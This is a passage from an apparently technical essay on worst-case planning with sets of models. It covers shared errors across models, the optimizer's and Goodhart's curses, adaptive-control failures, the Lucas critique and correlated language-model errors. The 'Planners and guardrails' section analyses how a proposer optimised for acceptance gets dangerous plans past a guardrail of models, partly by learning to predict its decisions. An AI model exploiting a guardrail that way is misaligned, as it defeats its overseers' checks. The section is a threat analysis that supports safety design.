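If ten models err independently, the probability that all ten overrate a plan by more than s is the tenth power of the probability that one does. A single error exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.242, so all ten exceed it with probability of about 7 in 10 million. A million plans therefore have roughly an even chance of including one that all ten models overrate by more than 0.7. If the ten models make identical errors, they are equivalent to one model, and a million plans have roughly an even chance of including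 one overrated by more than 4.8.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 if each error is √0.5 times the sum of two standard normal draws, one common to all the models and one specific to that model. Numerical integration then gives a typical largest shared error of about 2.8. The table shows how adding models changes this error in each case. All the figures are medians, in units of one model's standard deviation.

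| Number of models | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

A negative figure means that the set covers all million plans, because at least one model underrates each of them. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all K models overrate a given plan is 1 in 2^K, or about one in a million for 20 models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1 in K + 1. All the models overrate a plan when the common part of the error, with its sign reversed, is lower than each of the K model-specific parts. These are K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. With ten models, the chance is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 for independent errors. Reducing the typical largest shared error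 to zero takes about 20 models with independent errors, but about 1.4 million with a correlation of 0.5.

Engineers know this problem from redundant components. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n uses, then both fail together at most once in n² uses. If the two components always fail on the same uses, the second adds no protection.

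Searching more plans raises the largest shared error, but slowly. With a trillion plans and ten models, it is typically about 1.5 for independent errors, 4.5 for a correlation of 0.5 and 7.1 for identical errors. For simplicity, these figures assume that errors are normal and equally correlated, which real errors need not be. A later section covers the correlations that researchers have measured between actual models.

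Lan and colleagues were concerned with errors that came from limited data, so they could make the errors nearly independent by training each estimate on a different random sample. For actions with equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ, they derived a formula for the average gap between the highest worst-case estimate and the true value. With eight actions and no discounting of future rewards, the gap is +0.78τ for one estimate, +0.40τ for two and about −0.06τ for four. It approaches −τ as the number of estimates grows. Separate samples don't remove a mistake built into every estimate, such as a missing variable, so the formula doesn't apply to such errors.

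Too much pessimism can also hurt performance. In one test problem, an agent could leave with no reward or enter a region with very noisy rewards. When entering was slightly better on average, Double Q-learning, another method that tends to underestimate, learned a worse policy.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts studied the one-model version of this effect long before it came up in AI safety. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With ten options, it rises to 1.54.

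The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. A correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007 raised this average from the original paper's 0.22. With gaps of 3 between the options, the average disappointment is only 0.07.

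Their theorem follows from the inequality given earlier for the planner's loss. The error for the chosen option is at least the error for the best option. If estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error can't average less than zero. Under maximin planning with ten independent models, the shared error for any given plan averages −1.54, because it is the lowest of ten draws. The theorem then no longer guarantees disappointment, and a planner with few plans to choose from will usually be pleasantly surprised. If the models are identical, taking the minimum changes nothing and the curse applies in full.

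Smith and Winkler also discuss correlated errors, but between *options*. If the estimates for several ways to develop an oil field all use the same guess about how much oil there is, a mistake in that guess raises or lowers all of them together and has less effect on the choice. They therefore expect positive correlation to reduce the disappointment. Correlation between *models* makes things worse, because the models then overrate the same plans and none gives those plans a low score.

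In their Bayesian remedy, the decision maker treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, combines it with a prior and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. This removes the curse if the probabilities are right. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where those probabilities should come from. The question matters here because people turn to maximin planning when they have no prior they trust.

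### When a high score still means a good plan

The essay *Goodhart's Curse* makes a stronger claim than Smith and Winkler's. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, which combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the essay, a powerful agent that optimises a stand-in for what people value "will implicitly seek out upward divergences" between the two. On this view, a capable planner's search leads it towards the plans that its models overrate.

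The identity supports only part of this. The planner seeks a high score, so it favours overrated plans only to the extent that error contributes to the score. Suppose a million plans have normally distributed true values and all the models make the same error on any given plan. Across plans, these errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and independent of true value. On average, the share of the winning score that comes from error then equals the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the scores.

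| Standard deviation of true values | True value of the best plan | True value of the chosen plan | Its shared optimistic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 13.7 | 1.5 |

In the first row, "driven towards errors" is a fair description, because nearly all of the chosen plan's score comes from error. In the last row, the planner has found a plan almost as good as the best one, but the guaranteed value is still too high by 1.5, so coverage fails. The chosen plan is better than a plan picked at random in all three rows. When the plan has to be safe, though, a guarantee that is too high by 1.5 can be a serious problem even if the plan is good.

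The essay concedes much of this, noting that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse and that, with normally distributed quantities, the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

Its more troubling example involves errors of very different sizes. Five actions are each worth 10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. A planner with one model picks one of the bad actions about 90 per cent of the time, because the highest estimate usually comes from the noisier group.

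A set of models can help a great deal if their errors are independent. Ten such models will disagree widely about the bad actions, and at least one will nearly always give each bad action a very low value, so the maximin planner picks a bad action less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This rises to about 20 per cent when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 90 per cent, the same as with a single model, when the errors are identical. Worst-case planning steers away from plans on which the models disagree, so it works well when disagreement is a reliable sign of error. It can fail on plans where the models agree and are all badly wrong.

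*Goodhart's Curse* makes a similar objection to AI systems that are cautious whenever they are uncertain about human values. A wide search would find cases where the system is sure but wrong. Programmers could make the system's uncertainty broad enough to include something close to the truth, but according to the essay, the system might then never act, or the programmers might start to switch the caution off in cases that seem safe.

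### Extreme errors and errors that depend on the plan

The figures above assume normal errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. Many real quantities have *heavy tails*: the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error largely determines whether optimising a measure is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

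Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when selection for a high score stops producing good outcomes. They were interested in reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge, but the mathematics applies to any score that is the sum of a true value and an error. In one version, they keep only the options that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. If value and error are independent, there are two main cases:

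- If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of the surviving options returns to what it was before any selection.
- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the survivors grows without limit.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the series of posts from which the paper grew, explains this by how value and error usually add up to a very high score. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of draws at least four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. Extremes are so rare that a very high score usually combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a very high score more likely comes from one extreme component, which will be the error if the error has the heavier tail.

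Taking the minimum over independent models thins the tail of the error distribution. Suppose each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds s with probability 1/s² for every s above 1. With one model and a million plans, the largest error is typically around 850. With ten independent models, an extreme error survives only if all ten make one about the same plan, so the largest shared error is typically 1.4. With ten identical models, it remains around 850. Heavy tails therefore increase both the benefit of independence and the danger of shared errors.

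It is also a strong assumption that value and error are independent. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argues that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure works in ordinary situations and fails in others. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more imitation humans than real ones. Such errors don't behave like random noise added evenly to every option.

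Kwa and colleagues show with a small example how fragile the good case is. True value is standard normal, and the score adds an independent normal error with variance 4. Stronger selection then keeps finding better options. But if the score is made perfectly accurate for every option except those with a true value between −1 and 1, strong selection does much worse, even though the score is more accurate overall. An option outside that range can score very high only if its true value is very high, which is far rarer than a large error on a mediocre option. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected options tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, because options near the top of the range need the least error to pass, but their conclusion that even very strong selection gives a mediocre result still holds.

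Dependence can do worse than that. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. When true value and error are both normal with mean zero, a score above a high threshold t corresponds to an average true value of about

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. They assume that true value varies more than error, which keeps the fraction positive. If error varies more, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so options that score around 8 have a true value of about −2 on average, and a stronger search finds worse options. This needs no heavy tails. It needs large errors that tend to be positive where true value is low, as might happen if the quickest way to a predicted success does damage that none of the models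 represent.

In the heavy-tailed example, true value is never below zero and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly when true value is small. Selection then drives true value towards zero. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness isn't a reliable guide to how selection affects true value once value and error are linked.

The little evidence from real systems also suggests that error and true value are linked. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. For one model, they also ran a guided search for high-scoring strings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that optimising too hard against small reward models lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues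 think dependence between error and true value is the likely explanation, though they allow that a better search might uncover heavy tails. Reward models judge text rather than predict the consequences of plans, so this is only indirect evidence about world models. But world models that learn from ordinary situations would plausibly have the same weakness, with small errors for familiar plans and large ones for unfamiliar plans.

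### How a small error becomes a large one

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that a planner may go badly wrong even when its model set has only small errors everywhere, because the planner has to learn which model is the accurate one.

In this setting, d numbers describe each action, and a linear model predicts the action's reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. No linear model is exactly right, but one is accurate to within ε for every action. The learner doesn't know which one, so it checks the rewards of some actions, fits the weights to those rewards and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

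The fitted prediction for an unchecked action is a combination of the checked rewards, and those rewards' deviations from linearity, each up to ε, can add up. Even if the learner chooses the actions to check as well as possible, the total can reach about ε√(2d). The prediction is then off by at most ε(1 + √(2d)), and the chosen action may fall short of the best one by twice that. With ε = 0.01 and d = 200, the prediction can be off by 0.21 and the loss can reach 0.42. For this d, the method needs about 1,350 checks, however many actions there are.

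Solving the problem with more checks can take a very large number of them. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some sets of actions, finding one within δ of the best takes at least ½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²) checks on average. In the example, getting within 0.011 could take more than 400 million checks.

Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem. If the test actions come from the same distribution as the training actions, the average squared error after n observations is roughly d/n + ε², where ε² is not multiplied by d. A model can therefore have a typical error near 0.01 in tests and a much larger error on the action the planner selects.

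A maximin planner can avoid large shared overestimates if it keeps every linear model that matches all the checked rewards to within ε. This set always includes the accurate model, which overrates no action by more than ε, so the shared optimistic error never exceeds 0.01. The planner's guarantee is then nearly reliable, although every model in the set is false. The factor √d can still make the planner too cautious, because another model in the set may greatly underrate the best action, and the planner can lose up to 0.42 by passing it over. This advantage over a single fitted model depends on knowing ε and on the set containing one model with small errors for *every* action.

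### Planners and guardrails

A guardrail selects less strongly for the models' errors than a planner does, because it only checks whether a plan scores above some threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold calculation could describe an agent that picks at random from the acceptable options. If plans have equal true value and their shared errors are standard normal, a guardrail that accepts half of them accepts plans with an average shared error of 0.8. The average is about 1.8 if it accepts one in ten, and 3.4 if it accepts one in a thousand. The highest-scoring plan out of a million typically has an error of 4.8. A stricter threshold therefore selects more strongly for error among plans of equal merit, even as it keeps out more bad ones. Quantilizers, a type of planner discussed later, are built to take advantage of this difference between applying a threshold and picking the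 highest-scoring plan.

Suppose dangerous plans have a true value of −2, and a guardrail rejects any plan that at least one of its ten models scores below zero. A dangerous plan then passes only if all ten models overrate it by at least 2. This practically never happens if the models' errors are independent. About 1 dangerous plan in 18,000 passes if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and about 1 in 44 if they are identical. A guardrail that misses 1 dangerous plan in 18,000 is a strong safeguard if the system that proposes plans rarely comes up with dangerous ones and doesn't try to get them accepted.

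The exploding-bandit experiment tested a proposer of roughly this kind. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that chose actions at random, favouring those it expected to yield higher rewards. High rewards caused the explosions, so this preference made dangerous actions more likely, but the agent never learned which actions the guardrail would accept.

The protection weakens once somebody optimises the proposer to get plans accepted. Suppose a million dangerous plans would each give the proposer more reward than any safe plan. With a correlation of 0.5, about 56 of them pass the guardrail. A proposer that searches for the most rewarding acceptable plan will find one of those 56. Ordinary training has the same effect as deliberate search if it rewards accepted plans and gives nothing for rejected ones. If the proposer's reward is the worst-case value, the proposer and guardrail together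 are a maximin planner.

Operators could limit the number of attempts, for example by shutting the system down after ten rejections. If the models' errors are unrelated, a proposer that submits only dangerous plans would then get one through about once in 1,800 runs. This works as long as the proposer has to submit a plan to find out whether it passes. A capable proposer that has learned to predict the guardrail's decisions can discard plans that would fail before submitting them, so the operators would see few or no rejections.

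## Situations that the planner's own actions create

The previous section assumed that each plan has a fixed true value and calculated which plans a search would choose when the models share optimistic errors. But carrying out a plan changes the world, and the change can make accurate models inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the use of powerful AI will probably create situations without precedent, so designers should assume that deployment will differ from testing. A plan can push a physical system into a regime that the models leave out, change how people behave, or determine which data the planner learns from.

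### A controller that outruns its models

Control engineers found a clear example in the 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, to steer a system, called the *plant*, whose properties nobody knows exactly. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers are stable and bring the plant's output to the desired output. The proofs covered every plant in a certain class and required the designer to know an upper limit on the plant's complexity. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states this premise as "the plant model is in the *model set*".

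Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, attacked the premise, because every physical system has fast dynamics that a practical model leaves out. The journal version, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulates this plant:

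2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The first factor represents a slow response that takes about a second, and the second represents a fast component with a time scale of about a fifteenth of a second. The controller's design accounts only for a slow response. Its control signal is k·r − K·y, where r is the command and y is the measured output, and it adjusts both k and K as it runs. K is the *feedback gain*, which sets how strongly the control signal opposes the output.

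If the plant consisted only of the slow factor, the system would be stable for every positive gain K. With the fast component included, a standard stability test gives an upper limit of about 17. The controller starts at K = 0.65 and needs only about 1, so it seems to stay well below that limit.

In one run, Rohrs and colleagues set the command to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 to the output. The controller raises the feedback gain K at a rate equal to the error multiplied by the measured output. When the command is zero, the two are equal, so the rate is a square and K can only rise. This is harmless if the plant is in the design class and there is no disturbance, because the error goes to zero and K stops rising. With the disturbance, feedback reduces the measured output to about 3/(1 + 2K) but never to zero, so K keeps rising. The output stayed settled for a long time while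 K grew, and then the system became unstable.

According to the formula for the error, K passes 17 after roughly 800 seconds. By then the measured output has fallen from 1.3 to less than 0.1, so an operator who watched only performance would have seen steady improvement. Rohrs and colleagues note that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. If the disturbance were 0.3, failure would take about 22 hours, so a one-hour test would show nothing wrong.

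The controller can also fail without this slow drift. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives after the output has reversed and adds to the oscillation. A command containing a sine wave at this frequency made the system unstable. A command with a slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second left it stable, but a disturbance at 8 radians per second destabilized it through the drift in K.

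A maximin planner would make the same mistake as an adaptive controller if it had the same kind of models. For example, its models could be all plants of the form b/(s + a), with a between 0.5 and 2 and b between 1 and 4, and it could choose K to reduce the effect of a constant disturbance as much as possible.

| Feedback gain K | Disturbance left in the least favourable model | Disturbance left in the real plant |
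|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 9% | the output grows without limit |

The set covers the first two plans even though the real plant isn't in it. The planner prefers K = 20 because more gain is better in every model. None of the models includes the effect that limits the gain, so the planner exceeds the limit by improving the worst case. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) draws the general lesson that a model of a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A change that an adaptive algorithm recommends may therefore introduce instability.

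### What the repairs assume

In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers couldn't use any of the algorithms with confidence in practice. By 1985, they accepted the algorithms where a stable backup controller or another safeguard could take over. Engineers also developed methods to stop the drift. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) sorts these methods into those that rely on informative command signals and those that change the adjustment rule. Three changes to the rule are common.

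A *dead zone* stops the adjustment whenever the error is below a chosen size. In the run with a disturbance of 3, a dead zone of 0.5 would stop K at 2.5. With a disturbance of 30, K would have to reach 29.5 before the dead zone stopped it, and the plant would fail first. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. *Robust MRAC augmentation of flight control laws for center of gravity adaptation* (2016) adds that the right width depends on the size of the signals, which makes it hard to choose one for an aircraft that has to follow both small and large commands.

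*Projection* puts a hard limit on K. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded, whatever the command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes those in the Rohrs example. The theorem assumes a known bound on the plant's unknown parameter and covers only neglected dynamics that leave the plant stable when K is at its limit. For the plant above, a limit of 10 would work. But Rohrs and colleagues also simulated a plant whose fast component was slower and less damped. By the same stability test, that plant's highest safe gain is about 4.4, so a limit of 10 would be too high.

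*Leakage*, or sigma-modification, continually pulls K towards zero. With a pull of 0.1K per second, the disturbance of 3 would hold K at 2.5. In a simulation based on the rolling oscillation of an aircraft, *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) found that a controller without leakage regulated the output very well, but its settings grew without bound under a persistent disturbance. However, *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that leakage leaves an error whose bound depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer can't calculate the bound in advance.

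More recently, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proved stability for a broad class of nonlinear plants, as long as the neglected dynamics stay below a threshold. Making a neural network model larger may reduce the dynamics it neglects, but it can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model can have a weaker guarantee.

All these repairs replace the assumption that the model set contains the real system with an assumed limit on how far the system can be from the set, or on how large the disturbances can be. An engineer can often measure that limit for a motor on a test bench. This is much harder when the system being controlled consists of people, because their behaviour depends on what they expect the controller to do.

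### People who respond to the plan

Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments used models to compare policies. The models predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, the policy and a list of parameters, which governments estimated from past data and treated as fixed. Lucas argued that the parameters reflect the decisions of people and firms, which depend on the policy they expect. Changing the policy therefore changes the parameters, so a model that forecasts well under the old policy can still be useless for choosing a new one.

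One of Lucas's examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. A simple version of it, in percentages, is

unemployment = 5 − s × (inflation − expected inflation)

After years of people expecting 2 per cent inflation, a planner might have a set of models with s between 0.5 and 1.5, all of which treat expected inflation as fixed at 2 per cent. For a policy of 5 per cent inflation, these models predict unemployment of between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent, so the worst-case guarantee is 3.5 per cent. The guarantee may hold at first. Once people expect 5 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent, and the shared optimistic error is 1.5 percentage points. Adding more models with s in the same range wouldn't help, but adding a single model in which expectations catch up with policy would restore coverage.

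The critique shows that such errors are possible, but not how large they are. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature in 1995 and found little evidence that the effect mattered much in practice.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of feedback for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Using a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ). The model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, with parameters θ′, would have a lower loss on D(θ′) than this model has on D(θ).

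For example, a navigation service publishes a forecast of θ minutes for a shortcut. A lower forecast attracts more drivers, so the trip actually takes 30 − 0.5θ minutes. If the service's models date from before anyone used the service, they might predict between 8 and 12 minutes. Publishing the worst-case forecast of 12 makes the trip take 24 minutes. If the service then publishes each observed time as its next forecast, the forecasts are 24, 18, 21, 19.5 and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 20.

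Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining of this kind converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5. If drivers responded three times as strongly, so that the trip took 50 − 1.5θ minutes, the stable forecast would still be 20. But a forecast of 18 would be followed by forecasts of 23, 15.5 and 26.75, and the swings would keep growing.

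This result is of limited use to someone who needs a safety guarantee. Retraining finds a stable model only by deploying a series of wrong ones, which may be fine for traffic forecasts but not where one mistake does irreversible harm. A stable model is also accurate only about the data that its own use produces, while a planner comparing very different plans needs accurate predictions for each of them. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly to the model, so weak feedback does limited damage. The same feedback also affects statistical methods that estimate a model's error from past data, as a later section explains.

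### When the response is to the policy itself

Human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to show why a million safe test miles might not predict later safety. These drivers respond to the car's general readiness to give way, before it has braked. The probability of the next state then depends on the whole policy π as well as the current state and action, so it has the form P(s′ | s, a, π) instead of the usual P(s′ | s, a).

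Bell, Linsefors and colleagues analysed such environments in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). The title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

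Bell and colleagues proved that agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal in the environment that the policy brings about. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box contains, so only taking both is ratifiable. An agent that settles on taking both gets $1,000 instead of the $1 million it would get by taking only the opaque box. In some other environments, such an agent normally fails to settle on any policy.

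Worst-case planning with ordinary models doesn't solve Newcomb's problem either. Suppose the opaque box is full in one model and empty in another, regardless of the agent's policy. Taking only that box then guarantees nothing, while taking both guarantees $1,000, so the maximin agent takes both. Aryal and colleagues instead used hypotheses in which the box's contents depend on the policy, and their worst-case agent took only the opaque box.

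The maximin agent that takes both boxes does badly, but it gets the $1,000 that its worst-case value guaranteed. In general, let e(π) be the environment that policy π brings about. If the set contains e(π), the worst-case value of π is still a valid lower bound on the value π achieves. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since it also covers environments that π would never bring about.

The guarantee fails when the set of models reflects only how people behaved under earlier policies. If other drivers cut in front of human-driven cars at 1 in 1,000 opportunities, engineers might include models with rates between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. Drivers who know that a car always gives way might cut in at 1 in 50, a rate that no model in the set covers. A verifier that checks the plan against every listed behaviour without assigning probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for pedestrians,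 avoids this problem as long as cutting in is on the list. However, few useful plans are safe against everything that other drivers could do.

### Wrong models that keep fitting the data

Experience should correct such mistakes, but the plan also determines which data arrive. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo examined the consequences in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). For a single agent, their equilibrium consists of a policy and a belief about which model is right. The policy must be optimal given the belief, and the belief may give weight only to models that minimise

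sum over actions a of π(a) × (relative entropy of the model's predictions for a from the truth)

where π(a) is how often the policy takes action a. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under mild conditions, if a learning agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The models in it can be completely wrong about actions that the agent never takes, which have zero weight in the sum.

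Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack described a case in which learning makes matters worse, in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018). They consider people who are sure that they are more able than they are and who have to learn about something else, such as the quality of their team. The following numbers are an illustration of their argument. A team's average output is

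leader's skill + team's skill − 0.04 × (workload − team's skill)²

so the best workload equals the team's skill. The leader's skill is 10, but all the leader's models put it at 14. The team's skill is 20, and the models allow any value up to 25.

The leader starts with the right belief about the team's skill, sets a workload of 20 and expects an output of 34. Output averages 30. Since the models all fix the leader's own skill at 14, the leader blames the team, and a team skill of about 16.5 fits the result exactly. The leader cuts the workload to 16.5, which reduces output to 29.5, and the new results imply a team skill of about 15.5. The process ends at a workload of 15 and an estimated team skill of 15. The model then predicts 14 + 15 = 29, and the real output is 10 + 20 − 0.04 × 25 = 29. Checking the model's average prediction at this workload would reveal no error, although both of its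 skill estimates are wrong and a workload of 20 would yield 30.

Heidhues and colleagues also found that the final action is further from the best one when mistakes carry a larger penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.04 to 0.06 increases the gap between the leader's final workload and the best one from 5 to 6.7, with the final workload still too low.

The leader's final promise of 29 is kept. The first plan's disappointing result removed the optimistic error, but a pessimistic error remains about the plan that the leader gave up. For a workload of 20, the final model predicts 28 instead of the true 30. This pattern is common. A planner tries the plans that its models overrate, so the results can expose those errors, but it may never try the plans that they underrate. The maximin gambler described earlier never pulls arm 1, so it would never learn that the arm pays with probability 0.95. Similarly,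 when a guardrail blocks a harmless action, there is no outcome to show that the action was harmless. Where safety matters most, pessimistic errors are usually preferable to optimistic ones.

Optimistic errors can also last if harm is rare or doesn't show up in the data. A plan that causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of causing none in 1,000 uses. Models with zero risk of disaster would then fit the record slightly better than a model with the correct risk.

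Repetitive data can also fail to determine a controller's settings. In a commentary published with the 1985 paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Åström traced the controller's failure to its constant command. To hold the output at a constant command, the controller needs k = K + 0.5. The (k, K) pairs (1.5, 1), (10.5, 10) and (20.5, 20) all satisfy this equation, so steady operation doesn't favor a safe gain, and disturbances can push the settings along the line until the plant fails. A strong, slow sine wave as the command would determine both settings. If the operator can't choose the command, Åström suggested adding small test signals or switching off adaptation when the data are uninformative, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

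Adding test signals is part of what the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called *dual control* in 1960. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that a dual controller probes the system to learn about it and acts cautiously to keep it stable, and that balancing the two is very hard. The balance is even harder for a worst-case planner, because the most informative experiments are often dangerous under at least one of its models.

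### Novelty inside and outside the model set

A planner's models can cover situations it has never encountered. We can know that the plant will fail at K = 20 without having run it there. If the set had included one model with a suitable fast component, the worst-case value of that gain would have been very bad, and the planner would have stopped below the limit without any data from beyond it. The same is true of a model in which people come to expect higher inflation. This ability to cover new situations is the main advantage of models over tests, and it supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that unprecedented situations call for a model-based approach.

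The advantage disappears when no model in the set contains the relevant mechanism. Data can eventually show that every model fits badly, but only after the plan is under way. The models also may not disagree beforehand. In the table of feedback gains, the least favourable model's prediction improves smoothly as K passes 17, the point where the real plant becomes unstable.

A set that lacks the mechanism can still cover a plan if one of its models is pessimistic for some other reason. In the inflation example, a model with s = 0, in which inflation never affects unemployment, is wrong about the short run but correctly predicts the eventual 5 per cent unemployment under the new policy. Adding deliberately pessimistic models is therefore a partial defence against unknown mechanisms. It works only if those models predict bad outcomes for the plan in question, and it makes the planner reject some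 good plans.

### Actions that make the models more accurate

Action can also bring the world closer to the models, and much of engineering depends on this. On a factory floor, fences keep people away from the robots, clamps hold identical parts in the same position, and lamps keep the lighting constant. Because engineers built the factory this way, a model with no people, no variation between parts and no weather is accurate there, though it would be useless on a street.

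Feedback has a similar effect. Suppose a plant's steady output may be anywhere from one to four times its input. If a controller sets the input to ten times the gap between the command and the output, the output settles between 91 and 98 per cent of the command. This reduces a fourfold uncertainty to about 7 per cent without any new information about the plant. In the Rohrs example, raising the gain K therefore improves the models' predictions at first, but they are all wrong once K passes 17.

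Worst-case planning steers away from plans on which the models disagree, so it tends to favour plans that simplify the world. This counts against the idea that a capable planner must always move into situations that its models describe badly. But plans that simplify the world aren't always available or acceptable. An inexpensive fence can make a robot's surroundings more predictable, but making pedestrians equally predictable would mean restricting where they can walk.

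The simplification also has to last, and the models may give the planner no reason to maintain it. If none of the models include people, the factory fence has drawbacks and no benefit in any of them, so they all overestimate the value of a plan to remove it.

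## Evidence on how often different models share an error

Models built by one team on one set of assumptions can all lack the same mechanism. Using models from separate teams is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on how often those models make the same errors. A worst-case planner needs only one model that doesn't overrate a plan for coverage, so the relevant measure is how often *every* model overrates it. Hardly anyone has measured this for world models. Researchers have measured related quantities for language models, reward models, Go programs and climate models, mostly on fixed tests.

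### Wrong answers that coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

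Even unrelated models would share wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But this makes only some of the overlap easy to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Someone assembling a model set could easily have counted them as independent.

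The overlap was greater still on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

This result is bad for voting but less bad for a worst-case rule, because at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The nearest equivalent of worst-case planning would be to accept an answer only if all 15 models gave it. This rule would accept a wrong answer on at most 1.6 per cent of questions, but it would also reject many right answers.

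### When every model is wrong

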